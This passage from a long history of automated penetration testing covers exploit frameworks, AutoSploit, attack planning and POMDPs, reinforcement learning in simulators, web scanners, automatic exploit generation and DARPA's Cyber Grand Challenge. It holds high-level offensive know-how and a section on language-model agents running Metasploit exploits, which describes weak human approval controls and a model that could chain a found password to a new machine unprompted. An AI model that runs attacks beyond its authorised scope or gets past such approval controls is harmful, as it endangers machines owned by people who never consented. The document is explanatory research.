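| From the internet | The exploit for W | Every exploit for W's open ports, including the right one | W |
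| Through W | None | Every exploit for the open ports of F, A and D, all of which fail | W |

The program takes control of W in the first run. The second run gains nothing and may crash a patched machine or alert the defenders. The Hail Mary would launch fewer useless exploits but have the same result.

The program builds its list of attacks from the scan and launches them in parallel, so the results of one attack cannot affect another. The process ends with a session on W, even though that session could read a file containing the password for F. To continue, the program would need the two credential rules from the attack graph of the same network, and it would have to collect the facts itself.

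### Repeatable testing as a product

Companies had reasons to pay for automation even if it found less than a good tester. Consultants were expensive, so most tests were narrow and showed a network's weaknesses at only one point in time. In December 2010 Core Security released Core Insight Enterprise, which used Core Impact's technology to test large networks repeatedly. *Core Security Offers Enterprise-Level Automated Pen Testing* (Network Computing, 2010) describes how the user named a system to protect, and the product calculated likely attack paths to it and then tried them. A diagram showed how far each attack got, so even an attack that failed to reach its target could reveal machines it had compromised along the way.

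Core Insight went further than db_autopwn because it worked towards a goal through intermediate machines. It also predicted attack paths and tested them with real exploits, two steps that earlier tools had kept separate. By contrast, rival products from RedSeal and Skybox modelled possible attacks from scans and firewall rules, much as MulVAL did. Core's researchers also attached a planning algorithm to Core Impact to choose the order of its steps.

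Repeating a test is useful because a company can run it before and after installing a patch and see whether the attack still works. The security director of an online retailer, who had tried early versions of Core Insight for several months, said he had run about ten times more tests than before. He expected the product to replace much of the manual work but never all of it. His figure counts tests rather than what they found, and he was already a Core customer. Core Insight started at $150,000 for up to 10,000 targets, or $15 per target at full use, while a one-year Core Impact licence was $30,000.

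### The dispute over AutoSploit

In January 2018 someone using the name Vector released AutoSploit, a free script that also automated the choice of targets. The user typed a search term, such as the name of a web server program. AutoSploit looked it up on Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and ran a series of Metasploit modules against the machines it found. By then Metasploit had more than 1,600 exploits, according to BlackBerry's *AutoSploit Developer Improves Metasploit Penetration Testing* (2018).

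AutoSploit's matching was cruder than that of db_autopwn twelve years earlier. Help Net Security's *AutoSploit* (2018) reports that the tool selected modules by comparing their names with the search term. A match was therefore no evidence that a particular machine had the flaw. The more serious difference was that AutoSploit took its targets from Shodan searches, which return machines belonging to strangers who have not authorised a test.

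According to Vice, the security expert Richard Bejtlich objected on Twitter that there was "no legitimate reason" to put mass exploitation of public systems within reach of unskilled attackers. Vector replied that the same criticism applied to anyone who releases offensive tools as open source. A researcher quoted in eWeek's *Open-Source Exploit Tool* had raised a similar worry when Metasploit had only 35 exploits, fearing that "script kiddies" would use it to take over machines quickly.

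Most of the experts in SecurityWeek's *AutoSploit* thought the script would attract amateurs but change little. Jarno Niemela of the security company F-Secure noted that his son had learned Metasploit at age ten, and that tools like AutoSploit leave obvious traces. Chris Morales of Vectra Networks was more worried, mainly about poorly protected household devices. The experts made these predictions in the week of the release, without data on later attacks. Vector's reply does not address Bejtlich's main complaint, the link to Shodan, which supplies a list of strangers' machines that Metasploit alone does not. High prices did not prevent leaks of exploit collections either. eSentire's *CANVAS Exploit Pack Leaked* reports that a 2020 version of Canvas, with more than 800 exploits, appeared online.

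### The frameworks in 2026

Metasploit and Core Impact are both still being developed. Core Security, now part of the software company Fortra, published new exploits for Core Impact in 2026, and Fortra plans to use the tool for continuous penetration testing. Metasploit 6.5 came out in July 2026 with about 4,500 modules, 422 of them added in the previous two years, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released*.

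That version also lets language-model agents use the framework through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. The first release, in May 2026, offered eight read-only functions, according to Rapid7. There are now sixteen, twelve of which let a model search the modules and read what the framework has recorded about machines, services, credentials and sessions. The other four, which are off by default, let it run a module, check whether a target is vulnerable, send input to a session or close a session.

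In the workflow that Rapid7 describes, the model looks up a machine's services, searches for a suitable exploit, checks the target, runs the exploit and uses the session's output to choose the next step. The framework supplies the actions and memory, while the model makes the choices that db_autopwn made with a fixed rule. Rapid7 does not report any tests of how well this works.

Rapid7 says that the arrangement keeps a human in the loop for all offensive actions. Metasploit's documentation describes a weaker control. The operator switches on a setting for the whole server, after which any connected model can call the four functions. Approval of individual attacks has to come from the program that runs the model. The server also does not require a vulnerability check before an exploit, although some modules perform one automatically.

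On the example network, a model with these functions could open a session on W, read the script that contains the password and try the password on F, although the framework contains no instructions to do so.

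## Planning algorithms and reinforcement learning, 2003 to 2022

Exploit frameworks supplied the attacks, but db_autopwn could not work towards a goal. In 2003 researchers at Core Security began looking for a method that could, and they settled on automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. From about 2018 other researchers tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns what to do by trial and error. Reinforcement learning can work without the description of each action's requirements and effects that a planner needs, but it takes a great many practice attacks.

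### Classical planning

A classical planner starts from a list of facts, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it changes. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, with each action's preconditions holding at the point where it occurs.

On the example network, the initial facts would include the attacker's control of a machine on the internet, the flaw in W and the connections between the machines, and the goal would be control of D. No plan exists if exploits are the only actions. If the planner also has actions for taking a stored credential and logging in with it, and the six facts about where the credentials are and what they open, it returns the chain through W, F, A and D.

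An attack graph could contain the same facts and rules as a planning problem. A program that builds the graph works out everything the attacker could do, whereas a planner can stop at the first acceptable route and so avoid most of the growth that made early attack graphs unmanageable. The planner still has to estimate which actions bring it closer to the goal. Metric-FF, a planner by the computer scientist Jörg Hoffmann, does this by solving an easier version of the problem in which no action undoes anything. Ammann and colleagues made the same assumption, known as monotonicity, but Metric-FF uses it only to guide the search.

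Hoffmann's *Simulated Penetration Testing* (2015) traces the idea of automating penetration tests back to attack graphs. Boddy and colleagues were the first to bring it to the planning field, in 2005. They modelled attacks by insiders, including looking over a colleague's shoulder, whereas Core's researchers were interested in outside attackers and software flaws. In *Attack Planning in the Real World* (2013), Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte describe how they connected a planner to Core Impact, work they first presented in 2010.

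Their program translates Core Impact's attack modules into PDDL, the standard language of planning competitions. One action, for example, represents an exploit for a network-management program. It requires control of a source machine, a connection from there to the right port, and a target that runs that program on a particular version of Windows. It gives control of the target and adds to the plan's total running time, which the planner tries to keep low. Core could measure these times well because it ran all its exploits every night in a laboratory of 748 virtual machines (Sarraute, 2010, *Using AI Techniques to improve Pentesting Automation*).

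In March 2010, Core Impact had about 700 exploits, almost 300 of them remote. Each remote exploit needed a separate action for every operating system it could attack, which produced about 1,800 actions. In one example, the plan reached its target with five exploits and four pivots. It had 19 steps because opening a connection and recording a captured machine also counted as actions.

Core Impact then carried out the plans, and a demonstration by Sarraute ended with footholds on two machines. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues ran the plans with real exploits on a test bench but did not report how often they succeeded. They noted that even well-tested exploits sometimes fail. For the larger tests, they used a simulator that Core Impact could attack as if it were a real network. These tests measured how well the planning scaled, using Metric-FF and a second planner, SGPlan, which splits a problem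 into smaller ones.

| What the researchers increased | Result |
|---|---|
| Machines | A plan for a network of 480 machines took 25 seconds and less than 4 GB of memory |
| Pivots | An attack with 20 pivots had more than 60 steps but needed no more memory than a short one |
| Exploits | Going from 120 to 240 exploits made planning 2.2 to 2.6 times as slow |
| Targets | A plan to capture 100 machines out of 200 took under 6 seconds |

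All of this assumed that the tester already knew the network. The commercial version used a variant of Metric-FF as its planner. Hoffmann, who had advised the company, explains that Core Impact first scanned the whole network and then gave the planner the most plausible configuration of each machine. The scans took time and created a lot of traffic, and some configurations could still be wrong.

The published model was also simpler than it looked. Its exploit actions only add to the attacker's control, although Lucangeli Obes and colleagues had argued that planners improve on attack graphs because they don't have to assume monotonicity, since a failed exploit may crash its target. Hoffmann points out that because each exploit leads from a captured machine to one more machine, finding the best plan for a single target amounts to finding a shortest path, the method Phillips and Swiler had proposed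 in 1998. Core still saved development time by using an existing planner, and could extend the model later. In Hoffmann's view, the product was useful mainly for showing security staff which attacks to worry about, and less for carrying them out.

### Deciding whether to look before acting

Suppose a tester has two exploits for a machine, and each takes 10 minutes. There is a 70% chance that the machine runs the software the first exploit targets, and a 30% chance that it runs the software the second targets. A perfect scan, which takes 1 minute, would show which software the machine runs.

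Without the scan, the tester tries the likelier exploit first and needs the other one 30% of the time:

*0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 minutes*

With the scan, the tester always picks the right exploit:

*1 + 10 = 11 minutes*

The scan would be worth doing if it took less than 3 minutes. A one-minute scan would not be worth doing if the tester were already 95% sure, because trying the likelier exploit first would then take 10.5 minutes on average. A one-minute scan breaks even when the tester is 90% sure.

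The scan matters more if a wrong exploit permanently crashes the machine, because it then raises the tester's success rate from 70% to 100%.

A classical planner cannot compare these options because it treats one configuration as certain. Given the more likely one, it would go straight to the first exploit. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) instead keeps a probability for every possible configuration, and this set of probabilities is called the program's belief. The model also specifies the actions, what the program may observe after each one, and the rewards and penalties. Its solution is a policy, which gives the best action for any belief that may arise, rather than one fixed sequence of actions.

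The belief changes after every action. If a result depends only on the machine's configuration, the program can discard each configuration that would have produced a different result, then scale up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the example without crashes, if the first exploit fails, the probability of the second configuration rises from 30% to 100%.

*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) gives an example in which the failure of one exploit makes another less likely to work. An attacker has two exploits for one machine, the first for an antivirus program and the second for a management program. Both fail if a Windows memory protection is on. Controlling the machine earns 100 points and each action subtracts 10. Once a scan has shown that the antivirus program is present, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value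 is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 points. If the first exploit has already failed, however, the protection is probably on. The second exploit's chance then falls to about 5% and its expected value to −5, so the best policy is to give up on the machine. A planning program that gave each exploit a fixed success rate would have tried the second one anyway.

To set the initial probabilities, Sarraute and colleagues start from the configuration found in the last test and estimate which updates the user has installed since. In their example, the protection is more than 70% likely to be on after 30 days. They considered this simple model of updates the main weakness of their experiments.

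### Breaking a large network into small problems

Even the example with two exploits has 20 states for a single machine. Six such machines would have 20⁶, or 64 million, because each combination is a separate state. Sarraute and colleagues therefore divided the problem into four levels:

1. Split the network into parts that an attacker can enter only by way of one particular subnetwork.
2. Within each part, compare the paths to the subnetworks worth reaching.
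3. For each subnetwork, choose the machine to attack first through the firewall. From there the attacker can reach its neighbours directly.
4. Solve a POMDP for the attack on each individual machine.

The program passes values backwards from the goal towards the attacker, so the value of a machine includes the value of what can be reached from it. A web server with nothing important on it can still be worth attacking because it gives access to the network behind it. The method never overestimates the value of an attack, provided that the solutions for individual machines do not. It can underestimate that value, for instance by committing to one machine in a subnetwork when the best attacker would switch to another after a failure.

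The researchers compared this method with a single POMDP for the whole network, on a layout that Core used for industrial testing. The single POMDP was feasible only for up to six machines and a few exploits. On these small networks, the divided method lost 1.96% of the attack's value on average and 14.1% in the worst case. The divided method handled about 100 machines and 100 exploits in under 37 seconds.

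The loss had grown with the number of machines, from around zero for one machine to an average of 4.37% for six, but it is unknown at that larger size because there was nothing to compare the result with. Sarraute and colleagues also did not compare their method with the classical planner that Core was already selling. They named this comparison as their next step, because intelligent scanning is useful in practice only if its savings outweigh the computation it requires.

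Their model has no action for obtaining a password. They suggest representing a password as an open connection from the machine that holds it to the machines it unlocks. In the example network, someone would have to know about the password on W and add the connection to F before the test.

### Hoffmann's ordering of models by realism

Hoffmann arranged these models by how they treat uncertainty and by how freely actions can affect one another. The simplest is a shortest-path problem on a known network, and the most realistic is a POMDP in which an attacker's actions can also undo earlier progress, for example by crashing a machine. Between them he placed models in which each action has a known probability of success, including a kind of attack graph with uncertain actions that Durkota and Lisý published in 2014.

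| What is uncertain | Actions only capture further machines | Attackers gain other things too, but lose nothing | Attackers can also lose things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lucangeli Obes and colleagues | Ammann and colleagues | Boddy and colleagues |
| Whether an action works | Proposed by Hoffmann | Durkota and Lisý | No penetration-testing model listed |
| How machines are configured | Proposed by Hoffmann | No penetration-testing model listed | Sarraute and colleagues |

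The middle row takes much less computation than the bottom one, and Core already collected statistics on how often each exploit worked. *Automated Attack Planning* (Sarraute, 2013) describes a planner of this kind that handled networks of up to 1,000 machines. If each exploit's success is independent of the others, the fastest order on average is to try them from the lowest ratio of time to probability of success to the highest. For example, if one exploit takes 2 minutes and works 20% of the time, and another takes 10 minutes and works half the time, trying the shorter one first takes an average of 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 minutes, while the opposite order takes 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11. Most of the computation is therefore sorting, which is fast.

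Models with fixed probabilities also overstate the benefit of retrying an exploit if they treat each attempt as independent. An exploit that works on 30% of machines then has a 97% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, but on a machine that lacks the flaw, every attempt will fail. Hoffmann proposed allowing each exploit only one attempt per machine. This rule removes the worst of the problem, but a failure still doesn't change the estimated chances of similar exploits, whereas in a POMDP it would.

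In 2017, Shmaryahu and colleagues proposed contingent planning, which prepares different continuations for different observations, as a compromise between the classical and POMDP approaches. According to *Automated Adversary Emulation* (2021), a paper from MITRE, which developed the attack-emulation tool Caldera and its planner, Shmaryahu's team acknowledged that the POMDP model was accurate but objected to its computing time.

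Hoffmann saw the full simulation of a human hacker as a much harder goal. Guessing a password, for instance, requires common-sense knowledge about people, and none of the models in his table included any. (Planners combined with language models came later.)

### Reinforcement learning in a simulator

*Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) is an honours thesis supervised by Hanna Kurniawati at the University of Queensland. Its main argument for reinforcement learning is that software and exploits change so often that keeping a planner's description of them up to date is a lot of work. A reinforcement learning program observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and over many attempts it learns which actions earn the most reward. Schwartz knew of no earlier study that had applied the technique to penetration testing.

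Schwartz built a simulator for the practice attacks. The state records whether the attacker has captured or can reach each machine, and whether each exploitable service on it is present, absent or unknown. The actions are scans and exploits. In the experiments, capturing either of two sensitive machines earned 10 points, and each action subtracted 1 point. The program started with the layout of the network but no information about which services the machines ran. With 16 machines and five services, there are 3⁸⁰, or more than 10³⁸, possible combinations of present, absent and unknown for the services alone.

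The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value *Q(s, a)* of taking action *a* in state *s*. After an action earns reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, the program adjusts its estimate:

*Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]*

The maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new state. Schwartz's table-based programs used α = 0.1, which moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the new evidence, and γ = 0.99, which slightly discounts later rewards. Suppose an exploit always captures the last sensitive machine and earns 9 points, 10 for the machine minus 1 for the action. The first success raises the exploit's estimate from 0 to 0.9, and further successes bring it close to 9. The preceding step earns −1 by itself, but its value approaches −1 + 0.99 × 9 = 7.91 because it leads to the exploit. Practice thus spreads the value of the goal back along the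 attack path, much as the divided POMDP method does by calculation.

Schwartz tested three versions on three 16-machine networks. Two stored their estimates in a lookup table, one exploring by sometimes acting at random and the other by favouring actions it had seldom tried. The third used a neural network, which can apply what it has learned to similar states. Each version trained for two minutes on a laptop and then had 30 attempts of at most 500 actions each. The table gives the share of attempts that captured both sensitive machines.

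| Network | Random actions, no learning | Table, random exploration | Table, favouring untried actions | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Single site | 97% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Several sites | 53% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Random actions nearly always succeeded within the limit on the single-site network, so the number of actions is better evidence of learning than success alone. The best possible score was 17 points, for three exploits with no wasted steps, and the best attempt by each of the three versions came within two points of that. The best random attempt on the single-site network took 69 actions and scored −49.

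Schwartz also tested networks of 3 to 43 machines, again with two minutes of training. All three versions did better than random actions on networks of up to 18 machines. Beyond that, the neural network and the version that favoured untried actions declined rapidly. The remaining version did well up to 33 machines but was worse than random at 43. On a network of 18 machines with up to 51 exploitable services, this last version stayed close to the optimum, while the neural network did little better than random actions. More training would probably have helped, so these figures do not show a fixed limit. Eight years earlier, Core's classical planner had handled 480 machines in 25 seconds, but it was given every configuration.

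Other researchers built their learning environments from attack graphs. Hu (2020) used MulVAL to find attack paths and a neural network trained by Q-learning to choose among them. Server data from Shodan made the computer networks more realistic. Such a program can only choose among the paths that MulVAL finds, so it would inherit errors like those in the Swedish test. *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing* (2021) says that models that treat the network as fully known tend to raise false alarms.

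### DeepExploit and real exploits

DeepExploit connected reinforcement learning to Metasploit. Its developer, Isao Takaesu, presented it at the 2018 Black Hat security conference, according to Packt's *Machine learning in penetration testing*. The program examines a server's open ports and selects an exploit based on what it has learned, whereas db_autopwn launched every exploit that matched. It learns with A3C, a method in which several copies of a program train in parallel and share what they learn. After capturing a server, it uses that machine to attack others on the internal network.

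*Deep Exploit*, a conference abstract by Takaesu, states that the program could succeed with as little as one attempt. This is a best case, and the abstract gives no success rate or comparison with simpler rules. Armitage already chose and ordered Metasploit's exploits without learning. DeepExploit therefore showed that a learning program could operate a real exploit framework, but not that learning improved the choice of exploits.

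### CyberBattleSim and the problem of credentials

In April 2021 Microsoft released CyberBattleSim, a free simulator of an attacker who has already captured one machine. Its networks can include stored passwords as well as software flaws, so it could represent the whole example network. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) describes an attack that begins with an exploit, continues with a saved credential and ends with database login details found on a web server. The attacker can attack the machine it is on, and can attack or connect to other machines. It sees only the parts of the network it has discovered.

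On a small test network, the best strategy captured everything in about 20 actions. Human players needed about 50 on their first try, and a program acting at random needed about 500 in one run. In a separate benchmark, some learning programs, including one that used Q-learning, reached human level with practice, while others still did poorly after 50 games. The network stayed the same, so a human who replayed it could also memorise the solution, which makes the comparison with people less impressive.

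Microsoft found credentials especially difficult for these programs. Reinforcement learners typically have no internal memory, so they can obtain a password and then fail to use it later. The number of possible actions made this worse, since a program can try to log in from any captured machine to any target with any known credential. For example, 10 captured machines, 20 targets and 15 credentials would give 3,000 possible logins, of which only a few would work.

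### From simulated networks to real ones

A policy can do well by memorising the network it trained on. Schwartz found that the same learning methods worked on several layouts, but trained them afresh on each one, so the results don't show whether a trained policy would work on a new network. Microsoft tested this and found that a program trained on a network of size 4 performed very well on one of size 10, and another trained on size 10 did well on size 4. However, these networks had a common structure, and the program could recognise familiar software on the new machines. An office network with a different layout and new kinds of weaknesses would be a harder test. *Smart Security Audit*, another study of Q-learning with a neural network, reports success against machines its program had never interacted with.

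Skandylas and Asplund reviewed the field in *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) and found that most studies had used simulators, and that reinforcement learning had yet to be widely demonstrated on real systems. The exception in their comparison was work by Zhou and colleagues on a network of virtual machines. Skandylas and Asplund could not compare it with their own tool because they had neither published code nor a copy of the test environment. They left DeepExploit out of the comparison and classed Core's planning research as simulation, although that research had also included running plans on a test bench.

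Training on a real network would be slow. Schwartz's programs needed from about 100 to more than 1,000 complete attacks to learn a good policy. A thousand attacks of 20 actions each, at 10 seconds per action, would take about 56 hours, and early attacks usually need many more than 20 actions. Someone would also have to restore the machines after each attack, and a customer would be unlikely to accept the resulting crashes.

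Simulators avoid these problems by leaving out much of what makes an attack difficult. In Schwartz's simulator, one exploit fits each vulnerable service and works with a fixed probability, and scans return clear results. CyberBattleSim runs no exploit code. Microsoft regarded this as a safeguard because nobody could use a program trained there directly against real systems. For the same reason, success in the simulator is weak evidence that the program could operate real tools or interpret their output. Some later work no longer assumes that the attacker knows the network's layout. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), the tester discovers the network gradually and learns a machine's configuration only by scanning it.

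Skandylas and Asplund built ADAPT, a tool that repeatedly updates its model of the target, scores the available actions by weighted criteria and runs existing tools such as Metasploit. It does not learn from practice attacks. ADAPT broke, without human help or prior knowledge of the targets, into two deliberately vulnerable systems and a virtual network used for training penetration testers.

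## Automatic search for unknown flaws, 2008 to 2016

Exploit frameworks and planners used known flaws, while other programs searched for new ones. Web scanners tested websites, many of which run custom code that no vulnerability database covers. Researchers relied on two methods to find flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most installed software runs. Fuzzing runs a program on many inputs to make it fail, while symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs would make it fail. By 2016, programs that combined the two methods could find and exploit some flaws without human help, mostly in small pieces of software.

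### How a web scanner works

A black-box web scanner tests a site as a visitor would see it, without access to the code. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) describes such scanners as having three parts. A crawler follows links from a starting page and lists every place where the site accepts input, such as a search box or an upload form. An attack module sends test inputs to each of these places, and an analysis module checks the site's responses for signs of a flaw.

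The signs a scanner looks for depend on the type of flaw. In SQL injection, the site pastes a visitor's input into a database command, which lets an attacker change the command. The scanner submits characters that have a special meaning to the database and watches for an error message or an unusual delay. In cross-site scripting, the site puts a visitor's input into a page without neutralising any code it contains, so the browser of anyone who opens the page runs that code. The scanner submits suspicious characters and checks whether they come back unchanged.

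Doupé and colleagues built a photo-sharing site called WackoPicko with 16 flaws and ran 11 scanners against it, eight commercial and three open-source. They ran each scanner three times. The first time, it had only the address of the home page, and the second time it also had a username and password. Before the third run, a person used the site through the scanner, visiting each vulnerable page, uploading a photo and buying another. The table shows how many scanners found each flaw.

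| Flaw | From the home page alone | With any amount of help |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting in the search page | 10 | 11 |
| SQL injection in the login form | 6 | 11 |
| Cross-site scripting stored in the guestbook | 5 | 10 |
| Page that reveals files on the server | 4 | 4 |
| Page that runs code from another site | 4 | 4 |
| Cross-site scripting behind a JavaScript form | 3 | 3 |
| Form that passes commands to the operating system | 1 | 1 |
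| Cross-site scripting behind a Flash form | 0 | 6 |
| Eight other flaws | 0 | 0 |

The 11 scanners had 176 chances to find the 16 flaws. They succeeded 33 times without help and 50 times, or 28%, with it. (The paper's text lists three scanners, not four, as finding the page that runs outside code.) No scanner found more than six flaws. Price did not reliably predict performance, since one of the scanners that found six cost £125 and another that cost $10,000 found three.

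The number of false alarms varied just as widely. One scanner produced none, while another produced more than 200 on every attempt, mainly because it misclassified ordinary page addresses as leaked file locations.

### Why scanners missed half the flaws

A group of students with average security skills found 15 of the 16 flaws, so most of the eight that every scanner missed were not especially obscure. Some of the eight were behind a login. To find one SQL injection flaw, for instance, a scanner had to register an account and enter the attack as the new user's first name. The attack's effect appeared only on a later page that listed users with similar names. Five scanners registered an account, but none found the flaw.

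Finding other flaws required several steps in the right order. WackoPicko asked users to preview a comment on a photo before confirming it, but only the preview page neutralised code in the comment. Doupé and colleagues think that most scanners treated the field as safe after loading the preview and stopped testing it. One scanner posted a comment that worked as an attack but did not report the flaw. Another flaw was in the photo upload, which only two scanners could complete, and only after a person had shown them how.

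The remaining difficulty was that some flaws could be recognized only by understanding the site's purpose. A customer could apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until the price reached zero. Every page in that process looked normal, with no error message, delay or stray code, and a scanner had no way to detect that the shop was supposed to charge for purchases. The only flaw that the students also missed was similar. Anyone who had the address of a high-quality photo could download it without buying it.

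Scanners could also succeed in an attack without detecting that they had. One guessed the administrator's very weak password and logged in, but apparently didn't detect that the response was different from the ones it got after failed attempts.

WackoPicko was a single site, and its creators chose the flaws, so the percentages are weak evidence about websites in general. *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing* (Bau, Bursztein and colleagues, 2010) tested eight leading scanners on a broader set of targets: a custom site and older versions of widely used web applications with known flaws. It found a similar weakness. Many scanners missed the stored forms of cross-site scripting and SQL injection, in which the site saves the attacker's input and the effect appears later.

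Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues (2012), in *Enemy of the State*, then built a scanner that tracks a site's state, such as whether the user has logged in or put something in a shopping cart. If the same request starts to produce a different response, the scanner infers that the application's state has changed, and it gradually builds a map of these states. This helps it reach more pages and test them properly, but would not help it recognize that getting a paid photo for free is a flaw.

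### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

Fuzzing is attractive because a tester who has a copy of a compiled program can run it as often as they like. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, a 2014 article from a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a simple example. The group ran each of the 1,168 programs in one directory of Debian, a version of Linux, with a range of one-letter options and a very long file name. In about 13 minutes, this produced 756 crashes from 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs.

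Fuzzing is bad at finding flaws in code that runs only when the input passes a very specific check. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number *x*, calculates 3*x* + 6 and runs some faulty code only if the result is 99. A fuzzer that picks numbers at random would need about 4.3 billion attempts on average. Symbolic execution treats *x* as an unknown. It follows the program's instructions, writes down the condition for taking each branch, and passes the conditions to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying them all. Here the condition is 3*x* + 6 = 99, and the solver returns *x* = 31 at once.

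The drawback is that each new branch can double the number of paths, so 30 branches in a row can produce more than a billion, and a loop can produce an unlimited number. Much the same problem made the early attack graphs so large. Some conditions are also very hard to solve, especially if the program scrambles its input with a hash function.

Many later tools therefore combined fuzzing and symbolic execution. An evolutionary fuzzer such as American Fuzzy Lop keeps any input that reaches a new part of the program and changes it further. If the fuzzer gets stuck at a difficult check, symbolic execution can calculate an input that passes, and the fuzzer continues from there.

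### From a bug to a working exploit

A crash shows that a program has a bug, but an attacker may not be able to gain anything from it. The Carnegie Mellon group checked their 52 Debian bugs by hand and found that only five would let an attacker take control of the program. Automatic exploit generation aims to find such bugs and prove that they are exploitable by producing a working exploit.

*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) described an early method that compared a program before and after a security patch. Such a patch often adds a check that rejects dangerous input, so an input that fails the new check is likely to exploit the old version. The method generated exploits for five Microsoft programs from patches distributed through Windows Update. It can uncover a flaw that the public doesn't know about, but only after the software's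 maker has fixed it.

Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, removed the need for a patch. They define an exploit as an input *ε* that satisfies two conditions at once:

*Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true*

The first condition is that the input makes the program do something unsafe, such as writing outside the memory set aside for it. The second is that the program then runs the attacker's code. The system uses symbolic execution on the source code to find an input that meets the first condition. It runs the compiled program on this input to see how the memory is arranged, adds the second condition and uses a solver to find an input that meets both. Finally, it tests the result on the real program, so it reports only exploits that work.

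The compiled program has to be run because source code can be misleading. If a programmer sets aside 10 bytes and the program writes 12, the source code contains an error. But the compiler may have rounded the space up to 16 bytes, and then the extra 2 bytes do no harm.

To limit the number of paths, the system considers only inputs that could plausibly lead to an exploit. If an overflow requires a long input, for example, it ignores paths that only short inputs would take. KLEE, the symbolic execution tool Avgerinos and colleagues built their system on, found just one of the exploitable bugs by itself.

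The full system produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, two of them for flaws that nobody had reported. More than half of the exploits took under 20 seconds, and the slowest took 21 minutes. Ten needed no hints, but for the other six a person had to supply part of the input's format, such as the "@" in an email address.

These numbers don't give a success rate, because Avgerinos and colleagues picked programs with known flaws from public lists of vulnerable software, and their results table lists only successes. The system also needed source code, and its exploits did not get past two standard defences, one that moves a program's contents to random places in memory and one that stops the program from running data as code.

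*Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (2012), by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, describes the group's next system, Mayhem, which worked without source code. It generated exploits for four of the five exploitable Debian bugs, in 0.5 to 28 seconds. On the fifth, the solver could not handle one condition, which turned out to be unnecessary. Once the researchers had removed it, Mayhem generated an exploit in less than five seconds. Every exploit Mayhem reports is real, but as the fifth bug shows, a program in which it finds nothing may still be exploitable.

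The group later ran Mayhem on all 37,391 programs in Debian. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that open a command line, at $21 each. The exploits were cheap, but fewer than 2% of the bugs led to one. Many of the affected programs would be of little use to an intruder, who usually has to reach a program over a network or get it to open a file.

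*Automatic Exploit Generation* reports that in early 2013 such tools could handle programs the size of common Linux utilities, but not web browsers or document readers, whose bugs lie much deeper. Like the web scanners, they also struggled with programs that require a login and then several messages in sequence. In *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, Heelan describes similar limits in a system he built in 2009. It worked on targets with few protections, such as cheap connected devices, but nobody knew how to scale the approach to a browser.

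### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a machines-only hacking contest in Las Vegas. More than 100 teams had registered, and seven reached the final. DARPA gave each finalist 64 powerful servers and kept the servers separate from the human teams. The final lasted just over nine hours and 96 rounds, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event.

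Each system received the same compiled programs, which DARPA had commissioned for the contest. It had to find flaws in them, repair its own copies and attack its rivals' copies. A system earned points for exploits that worked against other teams and for keeping its own programs secure, functional and fast. A patch that slowed a program down reduced the score, and installing any patch meant losing a round of defence points. Rivals could also examine each patch and look for a way around it.

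Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. DARPA (2016) awarded second place to Xandra and third to Mechanical Phish, from a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution, but Brumley, whose company built the system, notes that symbolic execution had often led the fuzzer to the right place.

The ranking depended on more than attacking ability. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues report in *Mechanical Phish* (2018) that their third-placed system exploited 15 of the 82 programs, more than any other, while the next best exploited 11. Mayhem broke down halfway through and found no new exploits afterwards, but it stayed ahead because its programs kept running while its rivals lost points. Xandra's developers report in *Xandra* (2018) that it came first in security but only fourth in proving flaws in other teams' programs.

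Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later recalculated the scores under other strategies. Their system, Mechanical Phish, would have won if it had waited to install each patch until it had an exploit for the same program. A system that neither attacked nor patched would have come third, just ahead of Mechanical Phish's actual score. They were explaining their own defeat, but the calculation did not favor the idle system, because it assumed that any exploit used against one team would also have worked against that system.

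Mechanical Phish's developers blame its low number of exploits partly on errors in their code and partly on their method. The system started from an input that crashed a program and tried a fixed list of techniques for turning the crash into an exploit. A human often uses other functions of the program first, to arrange its memory so that the bug becomes useful. Mechanical Phish could not do this, so it depended on the fuzzer producing a crash in which everything the exploit needed was already in place.

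Mayhem then played against 14 human teams in the annual contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The organisers had adopted the machine contest's format so that Mayhem could take part. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, said beforehand that any result other than last place would be shocking, and Mayhem did come last. It scored 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners. It was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. Teams also earned points for defence and uptime, as the idle system's hypothetical score shows, so the small gap to the next team does not mean that Mayhem found almost as many flaws.

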